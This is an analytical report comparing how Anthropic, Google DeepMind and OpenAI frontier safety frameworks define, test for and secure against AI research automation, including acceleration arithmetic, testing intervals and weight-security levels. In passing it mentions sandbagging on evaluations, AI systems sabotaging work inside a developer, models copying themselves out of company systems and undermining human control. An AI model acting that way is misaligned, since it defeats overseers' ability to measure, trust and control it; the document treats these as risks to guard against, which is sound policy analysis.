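Google DeepMind's higher CCL has always required full automation, but the condition on cost has become easier to meet. FSF 1.0 described automating the whole AI R&D pipeline "at a fraction of human labor costs", which might allow hyperbolic growth (growth faster than any exponential). FSF 2.0 required only a "competitive cost", so a model that did the work for nearly the same cost as people would now count.

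The difference may be smaller than it appears, because FSF 2.0 compared the model's cost with the cost of humans using AI tools. If those tools halve the cost of research, a model that is competitive with the humans using them already costs only half as much as researchers without tools. The comparison also becomes more demanding as the tools improve and human research gets cheaper.

FSF 3.0 replaced the pipeline with "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" and required "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The new wording is easier to apply, because a team has a budget and a list of projects. But "any team" could mean that a model must be able to replace every such team, which would keep the threshold close to the old one, or that replacing a single team is enough, which would make it much lower. The name of the CCL, "automation level 1", and the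 company's warning that such a model could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time support the more demanding reading. Google DeepMind repeated the wording of both research CCLs in FSF 3.1, so the thresholds did not change in 2026.

### Comparing twofold, threefold and fivefold acceleration

Google DeepMind's 3X, the 2x used by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's fivefold acceleration refer to different things, but Anthropic's estimates can be used to put them roughly on one scale. The calculations below are this report's own and do not come from any of the frameworks.

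Since the yearly gains multiply, the natural measure of pace is the logarithm of the growth factor. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress then means getting three years of better algorithms in one, or 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8, which is about 22. If computation and post-training enhancements grow as before, effective compute rises by 4.2 × 22 × 3, or about 280-fold, in the year. The overall pace compared with normal is

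(ln 4.2 + 3 ln 2.8 + ln 3) / (ln 4.2 + ln 2.8 + ln 3) = 5.62 / 3.56 ≈ 1.6.

If "algorithmic progress" includes post-training enhancements, their term triples as well, and the result is 7.82 / 3.56, or about 2.2.

| What speeds up | Growth in effective compute in one year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35x | 1 |
| Algorithms, to three times the usual pace | About 280x | 1.6 |
| Algorithms and post-training enhancements, to twice the usual pace | About 300x | 1.6 |
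| Algorithms and post-training enhancements, to three times the usual pace | About 2,500x | 2.2 |
| Everything, to twice the usual pace | About 1,200x | 2 |
| Everything, to five times the usual pace | Over 50 million x | 5 |

When Google DeepMind went from 3X algorithmic progress to 2x overall progress, it therefore raised the threshold if it had meant algorithms in the narrow sense, and lowered it slightly if it had included post-training enhancements. FSF 1.0 does not specify which, or define what tripling the pace means. If it means that the yearly gain triples, from 2.8-fold to 8.4-fold, the overall pace would be only about 1.3 times normal, and FSF 2.0 would have raised the threshold considerably.

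The same arithmetic shows how much Anthropic's clarification in RSP 3.1 mattered. If AI doubles the productivity of researchers, and all of that productivity turns into faster progress on algorithms and post-training enhancements, the overall pace rises only to 1.6 times normal, because researchers do not make the supply of chips grow faster. To double the overall pace, AI would have to make both kinds of research progress about 2.7 times as fast, or progress on algorithms alone about 4.5 times as fast.

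OpenAI's fivefold acceleration is the most demanding of the three. If its "several months" means three, those months would produce fifteen months of ordinary progress. Nine more months at the normal pace would bring the year's total to twenty-four, which equals Anthropic's doubling. On a common scale, then, any acceleration long and fast enough for OpenAI's lagging indicator would also reach Anthropic's threshold. The reverse is not true, since progress could run at twice its old rate for years without approaching five times.

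The common scale is rough because the developers use different baselines. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with an average for 2018 to 2024, the second version of Google DeepMind's framework with 2020 to 2024, and OpenAI with 2024 alone. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration would be 7.5 times that average.

The developers also measure different quantities. Anthropic's original definition concerned effective compute, and a thousandfold increase in effective compute need not correspond to any particular gain in a model's usefulness. Google DeepMind refers to "AI progress" without choosing a measure. OpenAI counts the time between generations of models, and its example implies that the step from o1 to o3 took about twenty weeks, since a fifth of that is four weeks. OpenAI also said that advances in reasoning let it release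 better models more often and with less training, so a generation may be a smaller step than it once was. The comparison therefore supports ranking OpenAI's lagging indicator well above the other two, but not concluding that it is exactly two and a half times as high.

All these calculations also assume that computation grows independently of research. In practice, the need for chips to run experiments would slow faster research down, though revenue from more capable models might pay for more chips and speed it up.

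### Whether Critical comes too late

One objection to OpenAI's Critical threshold is that the company would recognise it too late. At one generation every four weeks, three months of sustained acceleration would produce about three generations of progress, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace, and each model could have helped to build the next. OpenAI chose this threshold because it feared that, at that speed, its "current oversight practices" would not be enough to identify and mitigate new risks. Using the lagging indicator, OpenAI would therefore confirm that a model was Critical only after oversight, by the company's own reasoning, might already have been failing for months.

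OpenAI's threshold is also hard to measure. The company does not define "superhuman" for a research scientist. The term could mean better than the average scientist or better than the best one, and the value of a piece of research may take months to become clear. The lagging indicator also depends on judgment. OpenAI knows when it finished each model, but it has to decide which improvements count as a generation and whether the acceleration came from the model or from more staff and chips.

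A model can become Critical through the leading indicator alone, before any acceleration has taken place, so OpenAI does not rely only on the lagging indicator for warning. The High threshold comes earlier still and is meant to prompt the necessary investment in safety. Version 2 also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. Decisions about thresholds are based on all the available evidence, so the company does not have to wait for one test or statistic. "Sustainably" may also mean that the pace could continue for several months, not that it already has.

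This reply answers the charge of lateness better than the charge of vagueness. Every early warning depends on OpenAI's judgment that a model is superhuman or soon will be. If people inside the company disagree, the most concrete evidence left is the acceleration itself. The Beta gave the example of a model finding and validating a twofold efficiency gain without human help. The example was crude, but outsiders could at least have asked whether a model had done it. OpenAI removed it in version 2 and did not replace it with a comparable test of autonomous research.

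Other developers' frameworks are also vague. frontierrisk thought FSF 3.1 improved Google DeepMind's framework overall but criticized it for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

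Leaving numbers out has some merit. Anthropic's thousandfold growth rests partly on an informal estimate, and a company that strictly followed such a figure might impose expensive safeguards, or fail to impose them, because of an error in the baseline. But even a rough number lets outsiders see when a developer has changed its mind. They could see that Google DeepMind had replaced 3X with 2x and work out what difference that made. If the company comes to expect a larger acceleration before it calls progress "substantially" faster, the text of its framework will stay the same.

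## When and how developers must test for the thresholds

A threshold has no effect until a developer tests a model against it. In the first versions of their frameworks, all three developers set numerical intervals for this testing. By September 2025 only Anthropic still did, and it had replaced fixed tests and pass marks with a written argument about what a model can do.

### How often developers test

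| Developer | First version | September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4x in effective compute, or three months of post-training improvements | Every 4x, or six months | A report on risks every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | An aim of every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | First external release, then any materially more capable version | Much the same, with lighter checks after post-training runs |
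| OpenAI | Any non-trivial change in capability, including every rise of more than 2x in effective compute | Each "covered" deployment | No later version known |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a preliminary assessment checks whether a model has met either trigger since the last comprehensive assessment. If it has, a new comprehensive assessment follows. Anthropic measures the six months of post-training improvements in calendar time because it has no metric for how much they add. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can also order a comprehensive assessment at other times. If a model falls just below a threshold, the officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold gain until ASL-3 measures are in place.

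Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* gave two testing intervals, but only as an aim. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be an exceptional advance on earlier ones. This loosened the written commitment, though the old intervals may never have taken full effect.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the company assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they bring meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires assessment of a later version only if the company also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. To find such increases, Google compares versions after post-training runs, using general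 benchmarks and sometimes lighter forms of its dangerous-capability tests. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a critical capability level (CCL).

OpenAI originally promised the most frequent tests. In the Beta, it committed to running evaluations often enough to catch any "non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute increased by more than 2x or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The responsible team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board.

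OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has neither the 2x trigger nor the monthly report. OpenAI now tests "covered" deployments, which include frontier models it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, and updates that are much more capable than expected. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI explained that it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. The framework's change log lists the automated tests but not the removal of the 2x trigger.

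A trigger based on release suits weapons risks better than research automation. An outsider can't use a model to build a weapon before the developer releases it, unless someone steals it, but the developer's own researchers can start using it as soon as training ends. OpenAI partly covers this internal use. Its list includes significant agents that it deploys only internally, and if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, it will choose a version of the model to test during development.

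Google DeepMind leaves a wider gap in its testing schedule. It requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached a critical capability level for AI research, but the only assessment it ties to a definite point is the one at external release. It may assess a model earlier based on general capability tests after a training run, but it has not named a score that would require this.

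### What faster research does to the intervals

The choice of trigger matters more as AI research speeds up. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth in effective compute a year, a fourfold gain takes

12 × ln 4 / ln 35 ≈ 4.7 months.

The time is inversely proportional to the pace of progress, so it halves if progress runs at twice the usual pace. The table applies the same formula to the 2x and 6x triggers and also shows the growth that would occur in a fixed six-month interval (author's arithmetic).

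| Pace of progress | Time for 2x | Time for 4x | Time for 6x | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 5.9x |
| Twice as fast | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 3.0 months | 35x |
| Five times as fast | 0.5 months | 0.9 months | 1.2 months | About 7,200x |

At the usual pace, a developer would test about equally often whether it did so every six months or after every fourfold gain in effective compute. At five times that pace, a developer that tested only every six months would see more than six fourfold gains between rounds. A trigger based on effective compute adjusts to the pace because it requires a new round after every fourfold gain, but the developer would then have trouble finding time for the tests. Anthropic allows about a month for a round, and at five times the usual pace the next round would already be due when that month ended.

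Triggers based on release also adjust to the pace of research, provided the developer releases each generation. If research moved fast enough for a company to train several generations in a row for its own use and release only the last, a test triggered by that release would come too late for the first.

Anthropic's compute trigger adjusts less well than the table suggests. Its estimate of 35-fold annual growth includes a factor of 3 for post-training enhancements, but Anthropic defines effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, before those enhancements. Without them, growth is about 12-fold a year and a fourfold gain takes 6.7 months (author's arithmetic). At the usual pace, the six-month limit would therefore be reached before the compute trigger.

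Only the fixed testing interval covers post-training improvements, and it does not shorten when research speeds up. Anthropic lengthened it from three months to six in RSP 2.0. Six months of such improvements are worth about 1.7x at the usual pace, 3x at twice the pace and 16x at five times the pace (author's arithmetic). Automated research might well show its first effects in post-training, since a better prompt, tool or fine-tuning method costs far less to try than a new pretraining run. The officer's power to order an early assessment could make up for the fixed interval, but only if someone notices the acceleration. Anthropic described a combined metric for pretraining and post-training improvements as a matter for ongoing research.

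### The safety buffer

Because developers test at intervals, a model might cross a threshold between two rounds. A safety buffer is meant to prevent this. The developer sets its warning test below the threshold, so that a model passes the test before it reaches the threshold.

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic required a buffer of 6x in effective compute between the warning level and the threshold. It tested every 4x, so a model that narrowly missed the warning level in one round would still have been 1.5x below the threshold at the next (author's arithmetic). Google DeepMind left no such margin in FSF 1.0. It planned tests that it was confident would flag a model before it came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. It also planned to test at those same intervals, so a late round might have used up the whole buffer.

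Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in RSP 2.0. It wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the right buffer, though it kept the idea as an aspiration. Staff instead make informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do) will improve the results before the next round of tests. Anthropic also leaves some headroom in case someone steals or fine-tunes the model after testing and improves it with widely accessible methods.

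Google DeepMind replaced its numbers with an "alert threshold", a warning level that should flag when a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. The company may test more often or change the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer between the threshold and the CCL inadequate. This is sensible, but how large the buffer must be depends on the interval between tests, and readers who know only that tests happen "regularly" can't work out either.

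FSF 3.1 also lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model's risks remain acceptable and its capabilities are still far from the CCL. A developer shouldn't have to keep responding to false alerts from a test that was too easy, but the people who decide whether an alert was false are the same people who would have to prepare expensive safeguards.

Even a fixed buffer would give a developer less warning, and so less time to strengthen its security, if research accelerated. A 6x buffer lasts about six months at the usual pace but only about five weeks at five times that pace.

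### From set tests to written arguments

With RSP 2.0, Anthropic also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough below each threshold. The case has four parts:

- Staff identify the most likely and serious ways in which the capability could lead to harm, and argue that they have not left out any substantial risk.
- They run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and explain why it scored as it did.
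- They show that researchers with realistic resources cannot get useful results from the model, even after removing safety training that might hide its abilities.
- They forecast how the results will change before the next comprehensive round.

The revision dropped the fixed tests and required Anthropic to explain the results. Under RSP 1.0, a model that completed 49% of the autonomy tasks would have missed the 50% mark, whatever the reason. Under the later rules, Anthropic has to show that the model failed because it lacked the ability, not because the test was badly designed.

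Anthropic considers it sufficient to rule out both of its research automation thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, if a model has not reached the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. A model that has reached the checkpoint may or may not have reached either threshold.

The shortcut is more convincing for AI R&D-4 than for AI R&D-5. An entry-level researcher regularly does work that takes several hours, so a model that can't do such work alone can't fully automate the job. AI R&D-5 concerns the speed of progress, and a model could speed up research without working alone for hours, for example by doing a very large number of short tasks under human direction. Anthropic must be assuming that doubling overall progress would require more independence than that. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't argue for it in the policy.

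The shortcut also stops being useful once models can do such tasks. Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out AI R&D-4 had become uncomfortably subjective, which implies that the simpler test could no longer settle whether a model had reached the threshold.

OpenAI kept more of the structure of fixed tests. Version 2 of its framework uses two kinds of evaluation. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability, and OpenAI chooses beforehand which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower investigations that check the automated results, and they can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with all other available evidence, so a preset score alone does not determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

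OpenAI wrote this method mainly with misuse in mind. Its tests should approximate what an adversary could get out of a model, and its one worked example concerns biological weapons. For self-improvement at the High level, OpenAI has to estimate how much a model helps its own researchers rather than an adversary. The framework gives no comparable example of how to measure that.

OpenAI also loosened its commitment to outside checks. In the Beta, independent third parties would audit the evaluations at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or at the request of company leaders or the board. In version 2, third parties test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is available and feasible.

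Google DeepMind went furthest in accepting evidence other than tests. Under FSF 3.0, the company uses information about its own research progress "in addition to" evaluations when it decides whether a model is at or near a research CCL. It may also use this information "rather than" evaluation scores to set the alert threshold.

A model may do well on short, tidy tasks in tests and still save researchers little time, which a company's own record of completed projects would show. But an alert threshold that relies on a record of past acceleration could be triggered late, although it is meant to give early warning. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement as they might a published test.

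In FSF 3.1, Google DeepMind removed the sentence that let this information replace scores, but alert thresholds for any CCL may now draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". The company still describes early warning evaluations as the most direct evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic requires itself to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise. This rule matters most for research automation because nobody has a decisive test for it.

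Neither of the other developers has an equivalent general rule. Uncertainty alone does not oblige OpenAI to treat a model as High. If a model's automated scores stay below the levels OpenAI chose beforehand, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. OpenAI does, however, treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. To account for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, staff may assume a conservative upper bound for the true result.

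Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no CCL. It applies a stricter standard to stealth and situational awareness, where a model reaches the level if the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The research CCLs have no similar phrase, so in doubtful cases the company can wait for positive evidence of acceleration or automation before applying safeguards.

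Anthropic's rule is therefore the most protective of the three, but its strength depends on who judges the showing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They generally seek comments from inside and outside the company, but under the policy those comments may inform future methods instead of the current decision. For high-stakes issues, Anthropic expected to seek comments before deciding.

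### The shortfalls of 2024 and the case for fixed tests

When Anthropic published RSP 2.0 in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. The new version changed the relevant rule in each case.

| Rule in RSP 1.0 | What Anthropic admitted | Rule from RSP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | It finished the latest round three days late | Every six months |
| Use the placeholder autonomy tasks | It replaced them without amending the policy, as one reading required | An argued case, with no prespecified tests |
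| Draw out the model's full abilities, with 1% of compute as a guide | Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Match the efforts a realistic attacker would make |
| Keep a 6x safety buffer | It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer | Informal forecasts |

The missing techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Both can raise a score, so leaving them out may make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and said it had begun tracking such gaps. It defended the three-day delay, saying the extra time produced better evaluations. For the buffer, it relied on rough predictions. It argued that this was safe while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might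 need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The call for flexibility is open to the objection that the company missed its own standards and then relaxed them. This objection is weaker for elicitation, since matching a realistic attacker could take more effort than using 1% of compute. It is stronger for the buffer, where a rough forecast replaced a number that Anthropic had found it could not establish.

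Anthropic argued that fixed tests may miss new risks and may be much easier to pass than the threshold that matters, and that the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Its own experience supports the last argument, because within about a year it thought the placeholder tasks were worth replacing. Even RSP 1.0 did not fully fix its tests, since it left much of their content open and allowed Anthropic to decide, after a model had passed a test, that the test had been too conservative.

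One advantage of fixed tests over a written argument is that the company commits to them before it knows the result. This makes shortfalls like those listed easy to identify, such as a round that finished three days late or the use of different tasks from those the policy named. Shortfalls would be much harder to identify if the company had to show that a model is "sufficiently" far from a threshold.

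The developers are right that a test from 2023 may be poor evidence two years later, which is a good reason to replace tests often. But a developer could still announce each new test, and the score that would cause concern, before running it. Anthropic partly committed to this, promising to publish plans for its assessments and, where possible, to describe results that would indicate a model was no longer safe to store under ASL-2. OpenAI sets scores for its automated tests in advance, though it has not committed to publishing them before a round begins. Either practice, followed consistently, would restore much of what the fixed tests provided.

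### From rounds of tests to Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed what the company does at regular intervals. One section concerns Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models together. The company publishes them every three to six months, according to the news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*. It issued reports in February and August, six months apart, the longest interval in that range.

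A report on all models can show risks that tests of one model would miss, such as several models working on research together. But a fixed calendar interval has the same weakness as it had for post-training improvements, because it doesn't shorten if research speeds up. Anthropic can update its account of a single model between reports, and RSP 3.3 refined how it does this.

In RSP 3.4, Anthropic allowed a report to describe risks as of a "coverage date" before publication, so that staff would not have to rush their analysis of very recent changes. It gave a similar reason for extending the testing interval in 2024. The report of 14 August 2026 has a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days earlier. At the usual pace, effective compute grows about 1.3-fold in that time. At five times that pace, it would grow more than fourfold (author's arithmetic), enough to require a full round of tests under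 RSP 2.2 before the report came out.

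## Security required once a threshold is reached

All three developers call for stronger protection of model weights in response to research automation, and this is the only safeguard they share. Anthropic sets no deployment standard at AI R&D-4, and OpenAI lists only security controls at High. Google DeepMind also calls for deployment safeguards. These differ from its safeguards for misuse, but FSF 3.0 notes that measures against theft generally help with both kinds of risk.

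Restricting a model's use is harder for AI research than for other domains. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it can hardly train one to refuse machine-learning work, because its customers and its own staff want that help. Theft is easier to prohibit because nobody outside the company has a legitimate reason to take the weights. The developer also needs security earlier than most other safeguards, since a thief can steal an unreleased model. According to Google, the same security measures help to stop a model from copying itself outside the company's systems.

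### Which attackers each level should stop

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 security, as of RSP 2.2 | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, and states using broad, untargeted methods | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access |
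| ASL-4 security | States | Not specified |
| RAND SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading state agencies |
| RAND SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Those agencies' top-priority operations |
| OpenAI's High controls | "External and internal adversaries" | Not specified |

To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic must identify the likely routes to theft and build controls against them, such as encryption, limits on access to the weights, and traps for intruders. It expects roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. It must also plan for independent checks, including tests by outside experts who try to break in. Its leaders then decide whether the measures are sufficient and reapprove them at least once a year.

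Anthropic leaves the strongest attackers out of ASL-3 because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning suits biological weapons better than AI research, since a state with its own weapons programme may gain little from a model that helps beginners. A stolen automated researcher is most useful to someone with enough chips to run thousands of copies and test the copies' ideas. States are more likely than criminals to have those chips, so ASL-3 protects a research model mainly against the attackers who could do least with it.

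### Anthropic: from one requirement to two

In RSP 2.0, Anthropic set a single research threshold and required ASL-3 security "at minimum" for models that reached it. It expected to require a higher standard that would protect against attacks by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". It planned to specify the requirement more precisely once a model reached the checkpoint for software tasks that take two to eight hours.

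Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the old threshold in two and set a security requirement for each part. At AI R&D-4, where a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, "the ASL-3 Security Standard is required". At AI R&D-5, where a model can dramatically accelerate AI development, Anthropic requires at least ASL-4 security and expects that it may need more.

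RSP 2.1 specified the security requirement for AI R&D-4 without weakening it, because ASL-3 had been the only binding requirement before. The word "especially" implies that in 2024 Anthropic thought it would probably need state-level security for an automated junior researcher too, though it was less sure of this than for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic dropped that expectation for AI R&D-4 in RSP 2.1. This did not break a commitment, but anyone who had relied on the expectation could no longer do so.

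Anthropic raised the minimum security standard at AI R&D-5 from ASL-3 to ASL-4, but it had not yet written the ASL-4 standard. RSP 2.1 describes ASL-4 security only in a parenthesis, as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries". Anthropic committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. That deadline prevents the company from postponing the standard indefinitely, but it leaves very little time to build the protections. Protection against states may require new hardware and buildings, and a model already speeding up research could shorten the time available to prepare them.

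### The insiders removed from ASL-3

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in RSP 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company began using the standard. Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" but now promised them only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights.

The standard classifies insiders by access, regardless of skill or motive. An engineer who can request an hour on one of those systems counts as a "sophisticated" insider, and so falls outside the standard, even if he has no experience of espionage and acts alone for money. A recruiter without such access counts as basic. The revised standard therefore does not cover the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so the similar numbering of ASL-3 and SL3 can mislead.

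RSP 2.2 also changed Anthropic's commitment to strengthen its insider protections. That work had been part of the company's preparations for ASL-4, and is now part of its preparations for unspecified "higher security levels".

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of threat. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's refusals across many subjects, a more likely cause than theft. It also argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the level of risk significantly. This argument is weakened by the fact that one thief who publishes the weights can supply any number of users.

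Anthropic wrote that the threats at AI R&D-4 "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. If so, the affirmative case about misaligned models is the most important safeguard at this threshold, and the reason for requiring ASL-3 security is less clear. Anthropic kept the requirement, perhaps because some threats could still depend on theft.

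The emphasis on sabotage is also an odd reason for doing less about insiders, because many controls on trusted staff, such as second approvals, detailed logs and limits on copying files, would restrict a model doing a junior researcher's job too. Such a model would need much of a junior researcher's access, and perhaps access to the systems that run other models. Anthropic can use methods on a model that it can't use on an employee, such as reading the model's reasoning or running it repeatedly in a simulated office, and the affirmative case could rely on those instead. But RSP 2.2 does not explain why these methods would make controls on human insiders unnecessary, and Google DeepMind's reasons for protecting research models are largely about theft.

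The security terms of RSP 2.2 stood until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy with RSP 3.0.

### Google DeepMind: from a list of levels to recommendations

In FSF 1.0, Google described five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, but did not assign any of them to a threshold. It promised only that no model would reach a CCL without "appropriate" security. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. At level 1, the company would separate models under development from those in use. At level 2, nobody outside the core research team could access the raw weights on their own without an exception. Level 3 added hardened workstations for people who still had that access, and at level 4 the weights would generally be inaccessible to humans.

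Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) assigned a security level to each threshold and adopted RAND's numbering. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and SL4 for one that fully automates AI research. These numbers are not comparable with those in Version 1.0, because Google had equated its old level 2 with roughly RAND's third or fourth level. The old level 4 was therefore stricter than SL4, although Version 1.0 did not require it for anything.

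The security levels for AI research were the highest in the framework. Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks. It reasoned that the people a model would help most with biological weapons had few resources and were unlikely to be able to steal one, and that better cyberdefence might offset the harm from a stolen hacking model. It saw no comparable limit on the harm from a stolen research model. Someone with enough computing power could use it to quickly reach capabilities far beyond those in the other CCLs, which might be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. The company thought this risk justified SL4 despite "substantial innovation costs".

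It added that the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt SL4. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained this as a collective-action problem, in which one company's security does much less good if others with similar models do not match it. If five companies have equally capable models, a thief will try the one with the weakest protection. But the first company to automate AI research may have no competitor with an equally capable model for some months. During that time, its security alone determines whether the capability spreads.

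#### Security that counts as adequate

FSF 3.0 kept security levels 3 and 4 but added an alternative to applying the recommended level. Google may "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

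FSF 2.0 had already allowed some adjustment, but its example was stricter. Google DeepMind could reconsider a level if its model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". FSF 3.0 instead compares the model with publicly available ones that have weaker security, and it drops the condition about severe risks.

These changes made the recommendation depend partly on what other companies do. If two developers both protect research-accelerating models at SL2, each could call its security adequate because it matches the other's, and neither would need to reach SL3. This comparison makes some sense when a thief could easily steal an equivalent model elsewhere, but less when every comparable model is private, because each additional poorly guarded model gives thieves another chance.

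The alternative does not require Google to lower its security, and the company expects its overall practice to exceed the recommended levels often. Google also expects acceleration to come from whole systems, not from one model, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. This gave it another reason not to go beyond level 3 at that threshold.

#### More protection against insiders in 2026

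In FSF 3.1, Google left the research thresholds at levels 3 and 4 and kept the alternative. Its examples of adequate security now include an assessment "based on mitigations already in place", which is vague enough to cover most existing arrangements. But Google also removed the words "for example" from the sentence introducing its conditions for accepting a model's risk, so the conditions are no longer presented as illustrations, as they were in FSF 3.0.

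Google also raised the level for its misuse thresholds from 2 to a new "2+", aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Possible measures include:

- a dedicated insider-risk team;
- background checks for staff with sensitive access;
- inspection of training data for signs of tampering;
- exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers.

According to a footnote, level 3, which previously built on level 2, may now build on 2+, so the change probably strengthens the security required at the research thresholds as well. FSF 3.1 also extends security to cover unauthorized modification of model weights as well as their theft. This matters for research automation because a secretly altered model could introduce flaws into the systems it helps to build.

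Google added protection against insiders eleven months after Anthropic had reduced it. The comparison is limited because Google only lists what the levels "may include" and can still judge weaker security adequate.

### OpenAI: from hardened security to a list of controls

OpenAI's Beta required "asset protection" if a model reached High in any category or the company forecast that one would. OpenAI had to harden its security by the time the model reached that level, to stop thieves from getting around its safeguards by stealing the model. The Beta suggested restricting access to a named group of people and protecting algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

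Version 2 replaced this general duty with required practices for High models. OpenAI must model the threats to its systems, give staff only the access their work requires, and use several layers of defence. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, on-call staff must watch for incidents around the clock, and outside auditors must regularly check the controls. OpenAI calls the appendix with these practices illustrative but introduces the security list with "We will require", so the list is best read as binding, unlike the appendix's examples of other safeguards.

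The practices are more concrete than the Beta's, but OpenAI does not say how capable an attacker they should stop. It refers to standards used across many industries, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Anthropic cites some of the same standards, but an auditor can also use its list of attackers to judge whether the controls are strong enough. OpenAI could meet every item on its list without establishing whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

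Version 2 also has no separate provision for algorithmic secrets, which the Beta had mentioned specifically. The rule limiting access to "systems and data" may cover them. A model that automates research will produce new training methods, and a thief with plenty of chips might want those as much as the weights.

The timing changed little, since version 2 also requires security during development and requires early work on safeguards for models near a threshold. Version 2 does not yet specify a security standard for the Critical threshold.

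### Security requirements by threshold

| Version | Threshold | Security | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | Entry-level automation or dramatic acceleration | ASL-3 at minimum; protection against states expected | Added |
| RSP 2.1 | AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 | Specified; expectation of more withdrawn |
| RSP 2.1 | AI R&D-5 | ASL-4 at minimum | Added |
| RSP 2.2 | AI R&D-4 | ASL-3, without protection against insiders who have access | Loosened |
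| FSF 1.0 | Both research CCLs | "Appropriate" security, with no level assigned | First version |
| FSF 2.0 | Acceleration; full automation | SL3; SL4, both recommended | Added |
| FSF 3.0 | Acceleration; full automation | Levels 3 and 4, or security judged adequate | Made conditional |
| FSF 3.1 | Acceleration; full automation | The same levels and alternative, probably with more insider protection | Probably added |
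| Preparedness Framework Beta | High, reached or forecast | Security hardened against theft | First version |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | High | A list of required controls, with no level of attacker | Added in detail; strength unclear |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical | Not yet specified | Standard still to be written |

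## Safeguards against misaligned models and rules for internal use

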